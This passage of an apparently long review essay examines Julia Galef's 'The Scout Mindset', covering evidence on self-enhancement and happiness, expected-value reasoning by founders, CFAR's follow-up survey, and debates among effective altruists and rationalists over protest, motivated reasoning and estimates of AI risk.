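They left out three studies that had found the opposite, because the method used in those studies produces a negative correlation between self-enhancement and adjustment by itself. Other people, some of them mental health experts, rated both a person's abilities and their adjustment. The researchers then measured self-enhancement by subtracting that ability rating from the person's own. Raters who form a good impression of someone tend to rate everything about them highly, which gives that person a high score for adjustment and, because of the subtraction, a low one for self-enhancement.

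In ten studies that followed people over time, self-enhancement predicted later adjustment even after the researchers controlled for earlier adjustment. This makes it less likely that happiness simply causes people to overrate themselves, but something else could still cause both. Sedikides (2022), in *Self-enhancement and physical health*, cites evidence that the association is partly heritable.

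It is also possible that people benefit from a high opinion of themselves whether or not it is accurate. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, treat this and the idea that people benefit from overrating themselves as rival hypotheses. Suppose happiness depends only on how clever people think they are. Among people with the same IQ, those who think they are cleverer will be happier, and researchers will classify them as self-enhancers. Yet people who rightly think they are clever will be just as happy as those who wrongly think so. If so, scouts with real strengths could get this benefit without deceiving themselves, but other scouts could not.

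Together, these studies make it hard to argue that people who deceive themselves are no happier than others. They don't refute Galef's main claim, because they compare people by how much they overrate themselves, whereas she compares people who console themselves with falsehoods to people who console themselves equally well with truths. Some people who rarely overrate themselves may have no way of consoling themselves. To test her claim, researchers would have to teach one group honest ways of coping and see whether its members became as happy as people with illusions.

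### Bets worth taking

A venture capitalist once told Greenberg that founders have to believe completely in their startups. Galef replies that people can work hard at something that will probably fail if they consider it a bet worth taking. They judge a bet by its expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In her example, a die roll pays $1,000 for a six and costs $1 otherwise. The player will probably lose, but the bet is worth about $166 on average.

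Suppose a founder would gain $1 million if her company succeeded and lose $200,000 in savings and wages if it failed. With a 30% chance of success, the expected value is

0.3 × $1,000,000 − 0.7 × $200,000 = $160,000.

With a 10% chance of success, the expected value is −$80,000, and she should keep her job. She would break even on average at a chance of one in six. A founder convinced she will succeed would start the company whether her real chance was above or below that. This is one of Galef's reasons for wanting accurate odds. Her others are that accurate odds help people change their plans as they go and decide how much to risk.

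Her main examples are famous founders. Jeff Bezos estimated that about 10% of internet startups succeeded, then raised the figure to 30% for Amazon because of his own talents and idea. He told early investors they would probably lose their money. Elon Musk gave Tesla and SpaceX about a 10% chance of success each, although someone who had apparently worked with him said Musk couldn't conceive of failing. Both men had decided they could live with failure. Bezos imagined himself at age 80, looking back and being proud to have tried.

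These stories disprove the claim that nobody can succeed without being certain of success, since one counterexample is enough. They don't show that realistic founders do better, because Galef looked for people who had succeeded. A fair comparison would also include realists who failed, along with founders who were certain of success, whether they succeeded or failed. The stories also don't show that the founders judged their chances accurately. Greenberg pointed out that if Musk's two estimates were right and the outcomes were independent, the chance of both companies doing so well was one in a hundred. Galef agreed that Musk may have been underconfident.

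Such examples can be fragile. In his 2021 review, Alexander added one of his own, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who had put his chances of success at 20% to 25%. Bankman-Fried looked like another success at the time, but a New York jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. The conviction doesn't refute Galef, who never used the example, and a person can be honest with himself about his odds while lying to his customers.

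Expected value can also mislead people about how much to risk. Take a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and otherwise loses it. Someone who stakes everything ten times in a row will on average end up with six times their money, but has a 99.4% chance of ending up with nothing. Galef's advice is safer because she asks whether failure would be tolerable and tells people to think of their lives as a series of bets. Ten independent ventures, each with a 10% chance of success, give a 65% chance of at least one success, provided each failure leaves enough to try again.

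It is less clear that good odds can inspire anyone. In his notes on *The Scout Mindset*, Matuschak doubts that the freedom Galef finds in truth-seeking serves the same purpose as the morale people get from illusions. Galef herself told Greenberg that people are motivated day to day by the next deadline or last week's milestone, not by expected value, and that they think about the odds only when deciding whether to take a risk or looking back on one. This is reasonable, but it means that daily motivation comes from things true believers also have.

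### Seeming sure and being sure

Founders also have to persuade other people, and Galef used to think this required overconfidence. She changed her mind after distinguishing two kinds of confidence. Epistemic confidence is how sure a person is that a claim is true. Social confidence is how self-assured they seem, which depends on things like posture, tone of voice and readiness to take charge. Bezos told early investors in Amazon that the company would probably fail, but those whose comments Galef found had mostly noticed his energy, passion and preparation.

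According to the *Outline*, the book cites several studies in which people judged competence by social confidence rather than epistemic confidence. The book also reports that speakers lose trust when their uncertainty seems to come from ignorance or inexperience, but not when they explain that the matter itself is uncertain. For example, a doctor could tell a patient that nobody can predict how an illness will progress, give the best available estimate and say what to do next.

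In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned law students to one side of a mock court case. After reading the materials, students became confident that their own side was legally and morally right. The more confident students were significantly less likely to win, perhaps because they hadn't prepared for the other side's arguments. The researchers didn't randomly assign confidence, so these students may have differed from the others in some other way. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people should convince themselves in order to convince others.

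Dufner and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. People who overrated their own competence struck others as more capable but less warm. Self-enhancers in general made a better impression on strangers, but not on people who had known them a long time. Galef could reply that the strangers were responding to social confidence, which doesn't require an inflated opinion of oneself. But she says that social confidence often goes together with epistemic confidence, or certainty about what is true, and people who feel unsure may find it hard to raise only one.

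Her advice protects the speaker from false beliefs better than it protects the audience. Greenberg observed that "our goal is to be the best in the world" sounds almost the same to listeners as "we're going to be the best in the world", although only the first is sure to be honest. Galef agreed that people don't follow such wording closely, and called this a fortunate fact about human psychology. It helps founders who want to stay honest, but an investor may come away thinking that success is certain.

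### Teaching people to want the truth

If people's reasoning is biased by what they want, explaining biases to them will not be enough. Galef therefore spends much of the book on emotions. She suggests that people take pride in being scouts, so that admitting an error brings an immediate reward as well as a sting. She also recommends finding friends and role models who do the same. One of her own role models is the scientist Bethany Brookshire, who complained online that men addressed her as "Ms." in emails while women wrote "Dr." The post went viral, so Brookshire checked her old emails, found that men had used "Dr." more often than women had, and published a correction.

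Alexander finds some of this "a little facile". He says Galef spends page after page advising readers whose good feelings depend on false beliefs to try having true beliefs and feeling good anyway. He thinks she is really asking people to grow as human beings, which is known to be hard, and that she ultimately relies on peer pressure. He doesn't think that is hopeless, and compares it to psychotherapy, where patients may learn to hear a sensible therapist's voice in their heads instead of their troubled friends' voices.

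Galef's own book describes a danger in identifying as a scout. She warns that pride can turn a belief into an identity that people feel they must defend, and that people fail to become scouts mainly because they think they already are. Someone proud of being a scout has a new reason not to notice when they aren't being one. Her safeguard is to ask for examples of being in soldier mindset, because people who cannot remember any are probably not noticing it.

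CFAR, the workshop organization that Galef helped to found, tried to find out whether its training had lasting effects. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys (2015) surveyed people shortly before a four-day workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. They had become somewhat happier (by 0.19 standard deviations) and more satisfied with their work (by 0.36). They reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 before the workshop. Their openness to experience had not changed.

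The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year. Participants might have improved anyway, or signed up at a low point in their lives and then recovered. Keys, who worked for CFAR, checked what he could. Conscientiousness, for example, rose by 0.24 standard deviations, whereas people of that age normally gain about 0.03 a year. Persistent reminders raised the response rate of the most recent groups to 88%, and their average improvement matched that of the whole sample. These checks make other explanations less likely, but people who choose to attend a workshop like this may be unusually determined to change. Most answers were also self-reports, and participants who had learned that planning for obstacles is good may only have become more inclined to say they do it.

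The survey's choice of questions matters more for Galef's thesis than its lack of a control group. It tested for overconfidence, anchoring on an irrelevant number, the effect of a question's framing, and failure to think through alternative cases, but not for motivated reasoning or confirmation bias. To keep practice from affecting the results, Keys gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, which made the samples small. He found no significant bias on the first three problems even before the workshop, so there was nothing for training to reduce. On the fourth, the share of correct answers rose from 34% to 43%, which could easily have been chance. CFAR had earlier tried to score participants' epistemic rationality from interviews, but dropped the measure because it was unreliable.

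The survey didn't establish that participants saw more clearly, so the gains in happiness cannot show that seeing more clearly made anyone happier. CFAR (2017) later surveyed and interviewed its alumni about their effect on the world, and acknowledged that it was hard to guess what they would have done without the workshops. Anna Salamon, Galef's co-founder, later wrote in *Comment reply* that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped in building an art of rationality that helps people with difficult problems. Her best guess was that it had run into much the same obstacles as other self-help movements.

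## The argument among rationalists and effective altruists

The keenest readers of Galef's book came from two overlapping groups, rationalists and effective altruists. The rationalist community formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and many of its members work on or worry about the risks of AI. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Both groups already admired people who change their minds, so few members needed persuading that accuracy matters. They argued about how much the distinction between scouts and soldiers explains, and later about whether they were scouts themselves.

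### The first readers

In 2021 Rob Bensinger wrote in *Outline of Galef’s “Scout Mindset”* that Galef's book was "straightforwardly the #1 book" for recruiting people to effective altruism. He ranked it above *The Precipice* and *Doing Good Better*, which are about the movement's own ideas, and expected the movement to be doing more good in five years if newcomers started with Galef. Five years have passed, but there is no similar movement that started newcomers on the other books to compare effective altruism with.

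A commenter objected to recommending the book to people who want to learn about effective altruism, since Galef hardly mentions it. The commenter argued that statistics is useful to social scientists, but nobody would give a statistics textbook to someone who wanted to learn social science. A reply defended the recommendation, saying that a department might be healthier if it attracted students who enjoy the statistics book, since students pick up the basics of the subject in conversation anyway. The recommendation could therefore be useful partly because of whom the book attracts, even if it taught its readers little.

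In his review, Scott Alexander ranks confirmation bias above all other biases, which he considers cute quirks, because it explains why political opponents and believers in religion or pseudoscience don't change their minds. He doesn't compare how much harm different biases do, and an effective altruist might give first place to people's indifference to whether a disaster kills ten or ten thousand. But confirmation bias is especially important because it also keeps people from correcting their other errors.

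Alexander tried Galef's approach on himself. He defends free speech, but when he read that Harvard was hosting a conference on the risks of homeschooling, he at first thought mostly about revenge. He then realized that he tells other people to tolerate this sort of debate.

Alexander knows Galef personally and is sympathetic to her. The writer Freddie deBoer, who thinks well of the rationalists but finds them insular and arrogant, called it a good book that was "not for me". He disliked being addressed as if by a patient geography teacher. He also went through Galef's list of military expressions and found that few were military. "Shoot down" is, but "deep-rooted", "well-grounded" and "firm" have nothing to do with combat. One of his readers suggested that people defend a belief as they would defend their home, or a brother who has behaved badly. This is a fair criticism of the metaphor,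 but the difference between "Can I believe it?" and "Is it true?" doesn't depend on the metaphor.

DeBoer doubts more broadly that anyone can think their way out of bad thinking. He says books on irrationality have multiplied, but he hasn't noticed people becoming more rational. This is weak evidence, because most people never read such books and nobody knows how those who do would have reasoned without them. But Galef's side has little evidence to counter it, since CFAR's follow-up of its own participants didn't measure motivated reasoning.

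### From a book to a principle

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's main conferences and its online forum. Its *Core EA principles* lists scope sensitivity (saving more lives matters more), impartiality, recognition of tradeoffs and scout mindset. The Centre calls the list provisional, but in 2024 its new chief executive, Zach Robinson, promised to put these four principles ahead of any single cause. The *CEA press kit*, updated in November 2026, still includes scout mindset and now mentions "motivated reasoning". William MacAskill, one of the Centre's founders, also counts scout mindset as part of the movement's outlook in an interview with Robert Wiblin about effective altruism in the age of artificial general intelligence. A guide to finding work in AI safety, posted in May 2026, links to Bensinger's outline.

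Robinson gives scout mindset part of the credit for the movement's early attention to pandemics and AI safety. His best evidence is his own change of mind about AI safety, which he used to regard as a delusion of privileged technology workers. A friend tried for years to interest him in it, without success. He changed his mind after many hours of talking with people who disagreed with him about AI but shared his principles, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. His story shows that shared principles can get people to listen to an argument, but not that the argument is right, because people also adopt the views of those they admire.

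Some members found the principles empty. One called them applause lights, phrases that everyone claps for and nobody could oppose, and asked why scout mindset needed listing when doing anything well requires careful thought. Another answered that the movement's norms and writings already give the principles content. The Centre also considers how well applicants understand and practice the principles when it admits people to its conferences, which gives applicants a reason to look like scouts. One forum commenter worried that people who want to seem "scouty" may give up on their projects too readily, and thought the community would learn more if they argued for those projects.

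### Truth from opposed advocates

In a 2024 discussion of the Centre's principles on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter said he disagreed most with scout mindset. He argued that a criminal trial is as soldierly as anything can be, since each side is paid to win, yet trials often get at the truth. He added that a person may sincerely want the truth but look for it with hopeless methods. He would have preferred a principle about honesty, evidence and the testing of ideas.

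The reply distinguished the problem of how a person should form their own beliefs from the problem of how to design a public process that people can trust. It argued that courts use opposing advocates because a single judge with all the power might be corrupt, but that people know their own minds and don't need to guard against themselves in this way. It added that a defense lawyer who privately thinks the client is guilty must see the case clearly to argue it well, which is closer to scouting.

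The first commenter insisted that a prosecutor's reasoning is motivated. People are bad at judging their own impartiality, he said, so a contest between biased advocates can work better than one person trying to be fair. Much of science has progressed through people determined to prove their own theories.

His argument is the stronger one, and Galef's own book supports it. The reply assumes that people know whether they sincerely want the truth, but Galef says that feeling objective is no sign of being a scout. If she is right, people need protection from themselves as well as from corrupt judges. But besides soldiers, a trial needs jurors who have no side and rules that make each advocate answer the other. The advocates don't have to be in soldier mindset in Galef's sense either, since they can argue for a verdict without believing in it. The objection shows that scout mindset isn't sufficient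 for finding the truth and that some members of a group can do without it, but not that all of them could.

### Scouts at a protest

Holly Elmore, of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks many effective altruists and rationalists have turned the scout ideal into an excuse for staying out of politics. She describes people who thought the AI industry might destroy the world but shook with fear at joining a protest because someone might photograph them beside an "unnuanced" sign.

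She argues that scouts draw maps so that an army can win, and that the maps are useless if nobody fights. She compares campaigners to the insecticide-treated bednets that effective altruists buy to prevent malaria. People should weigh the possible harms of bednets before handing them out, but campaigners who keep having second thoughts can't do their job. She plans her protests as a scout and an officer, then attends them as a soldier, and she says that doing all three has improved her map. In any case, she thinks the argument for more time and more regulation is so simple that it doesn't require a very accurate map.

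A commenter replied that other people had scouted just as carefully and concluded that a pause might be harmful. It could let China get ahead, or drive laboratories to countries with weaker safeguards. Computing power might accumulate during the pause and make later progress more sudden. Campaigning could also turn AI into a partisan issue before the risks were clear, and a badly run campaign may be worse than none. Another commenter pointed out that Elmore was drawing conclusions from a metaphor. Real armies need soldiers, but that doesn't settle what people who worry about AI should do, and they can use information for things other than persuasion.

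Others suspected that the fear had little to do with truth-seeking, and that protesting just felt low-status or embarrassing. One person cringed at footage of a PauseAI protest despite believing that such protests were among the most valuable things anyone could do about AI. Elmore said this matched what potential protesters had told her. If so, some of them were mistaking what Galef calls soldier mindset for scouting, because they were avoiding a conclusion that would make them look unsophisticated.

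Much of the disagreement comes from using "soldier" in two senses. Elmore means someone who has committed to acting and speaking for a cause, while Galef means someone whose wishes bias their beliefs. A protester can hold up a two-word slogan while thinking there is a 60% chance that a pause would help, and that doesn't make them a soldier in Galef's sense.

The two can still be connected, because people may come to believe what they argue for. Elmore dismisses this as contamination thinking and reports that her own mind is fine, but a biased person would report the same. The mock court experiment is better evidence, and it contradicts her, because the law students came to believe in whichever side they were given. A commenter on Bensinger's outline, with long experience of competitive debating, said that believing your own case helps when you speak, which also gives advocates a motive to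 believe theirs. Nobody has measured how much an afternoon at a protest shifts people's beliefs, but it probably matters less than years of working for a campaign, where their friends and salary depend on holding the campaign's view.

Galef herself replies that activists need an accurate view of the world to choose their tactics. Her example is the Humane League, an animal rights group that used to picket laboratories to stop animal testing. When the group evaluated the pickets, it found that they rarely worked and that even the successes saved few animals. It tried other tactics and helped far more animals by pressing agricultural companies to treat farm animals better.

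The case supports Galef on tactics. It also partly supports Elmore, since the group learned by picketing that picketing didn't work. But it is only about how to pursue a goal. Nobody at the Humane League had to ask whether animals matter, whereas the people who disagreed with Elmore were asking whether a pause would be good at all. Jerry Taylor, a professional climate skeptic who appeared on television, is a better example from Galef's book of someone questioning the goal itself. He began to doubt his position during a debate, did more research, and ended up campaigning for the other side. The Humane League could also count its results, while a group campaigning for a pause can count signatures and laws but not disasters averted.

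The debater objected to Galef's treatment of a climber who faces a dangerous jump. Galef writes that there is no clear divide between deciding and carrying out the decision. The debater thinks there is a clear one for the climber, who should weigh the alternatives first and then jump without hesitating. A protest is like the jump, because nobody needs to reconsider AI policy during one, but a campaign goes on for years and leaves plenty of time to think again.

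### Whether the community meets its own standard

Five months after Galef's book appeared, Zhang (2021), in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, argued that effective altruists shouldn't assume they were less prone to motivated reasoning than other people. Linchuan Zhang worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organization within the movement. He quoted a consultant who had estimated the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for the company that made it. Rereading his paper a decade later, the consultant saw that he had favored the device slightly at almost every step. Each estimate was reasonable, the reviewers had noticed nothing, and he had felt objective at the time. If a result is the product of ten estimates and each is 10% too generous, the result is about 2.6 times what it should be.

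The second part of the critique applies even if no one is biased. People who think a cause is important go to work on it, and they then write most of what others read about it. Even if a hundred people started with fair guesses about whether jobs in effective altruist organizations do much good, newcomers would hear mainly from those who guessed high, because those who guessed low would have taken jobs elsewhere.

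Zhang reasoned that honest errors should fall in both directions, while motivated errors should favor the organization that makes them. He found several errors that favored the organization. The career advice group 80,000 Hours had counted some people's career changes among its successes, but when an outside researcher questioned those people, some gave the group much less credit than it had given itself. An independent review of a charity that prepares for global food disasters also produced a lower figure than the charity's own.

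He claimed only that the examples were consistent with widespread motivated reasoning, and he was right to be careful, because he hadn't taken a representative sample. If reviewers tend to check the most impressive estimates, most corrections will be downward even when everyone is unbiased, because an estimate is more likely to stand out if luck has inflated it. He mostly proposed institutional remedies, such as paying outsiders to evaluate the movement's organizations, and doubted that individual efforts to reason better should come first. A year later he harshly criticized his own post for treating the movement as a single body and causing a lot of heated argument, and said he knew of no decision that had improved because of it. Others pointed out that the organizers of a prize contest for criticism of effective altruism had cited it.

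*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026) applies a similar argument to beliefs about AI. Its author, Seth Herd, was a cognitive neuroscientist until the end of 2022 and now works on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that fit with people's. He thinks motives bias these beliefs in every direction. Some people want to look forward to a bright future, while others are attached to being people who can face the prospect of doom.

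Experiments usually find modest biases, but each experiment covers only one stage of thinking, and Herd argues that the biases compound across stages. People choose how to frame a question, then select, evaluate and remember the evidence. They also rely on other people who have done the same. He expresses each bias as a factor that multiplies the odds a person gives a favored belief, as if it were extra evidence, and estimates the factors for four kinds of thinker.

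| Thinker | Framing the question | Selecting evidence | Evaluating it | Remembering it | The same four, through other people | All multiplied together | Reduced, as biases don't always agree | A fair 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 58% |
| Careful about what they read | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 1.69 | 2.86 | 2.30 | 69% |
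| Typical | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 3.08 | 9.01 | 6.60 | 86% |
| In an echo chamber | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10.08 | 63.5 | 44.7 | 97% |

The typical thinker should be at even odds but ends up at 6.6 to 1, which Herd rounds down to 86%. He stresses that these are rough guesses, some rougher than others. The factor of 1.9 comes from a meta-analysis of which articles people choose to read, but he calls the factors for framing "pure wild guess". He sets the social biases at about the same size as the individual ones because he lacks good studies.

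Even the figures with research behind them are hard to convert into odds. Suppose the evidence on a question is evenly balanced and each article shifts the odds by a factor of 1.2. Someone who reads two articles in favor and one against ends up with odds 1.2 times too high, but with twenty in favor and ten against, the odds end up 6.2 times too high, even though the ratio is the same. A lower rating for an unwelcome study may also reflect a fair prior, and Guess and Coppock's participants shifted their views in the direction of the evidence even when they rated it lower. Biases plausibly compound, but the 86% could be far too high or far too low.

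The argument about thin evidence doesn't depend on the exact figure. Suppose a bias multiplies the odds on a claim by 6.6. If the evidence is 100 to 1 against the claim, a biased person gives it a 6% chance instead of 1% and is still roughly right. If the evidence is only 2 to 1 against, the same bias raises their estimate from 33% to 77%, and they wrongly conclude that the claim is probably true. Herd thinks much of the evidence about advanced AI is similarly weak. Experts develop reliable intuitions where they can practice with quick, clear feedback, as firefighters do, but nobody has had such practice with the arrival of superhuman AI.

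Herd illustrates the effect with a disagreement between two careful thinkers. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. The AI researcher Nate Soares listed several things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. Herd can get the same answer from both frameworks, but only with effort. He recommends scout mindset as a habit that would probably reduce the wish to be right, but doesn't expect it to solve the problem fully.

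In *Fake thinking and real thinking*, Carlsmith (2025) treats soldier versus scout as one of five differences between thinking that feels fake to him and thinking that feels real. The others include whether he is looking at the world or only at his model of it, and whether his concepts are solid or he secretly suspects they are hollow. He thinks the five differences tend to go together but aren't the same. A person could therefore follow an argument about AI without wanting either answer to be true, and still be working with abstractions that no longer connect to anything real. Carlsmith's advice includes slowing down and tying concepts to things that feel real to him.

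Readers of Herd's essay worried that it would make everyone less confident, including people who were already too timid. One had scored as quite underconfident on the calibration quiz in Galef's book, which compares how sure people are with how often they are right. Herd agreed that such people exist but thought there were few of them. Another reader said that when experts put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from 1% to 99%, the sensible conclusion is that nobody knows. Herd agreed, and said this made it seem obvious that governments should slow down work on superintelligence if they can. He had left that conclusion out of the essay to avoid turning readers against the rest of it.

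The commenter who answered Elmore drew nearly the opposite lesson from uncertainty, that PauseAI shouldn't be so sure a pause would help. Each could suspect the other of soldier mindset, but they also disagree about whether building superintelligence or delaying it needs the stronger justification when nobody knows the odds, and no self-test settles that.
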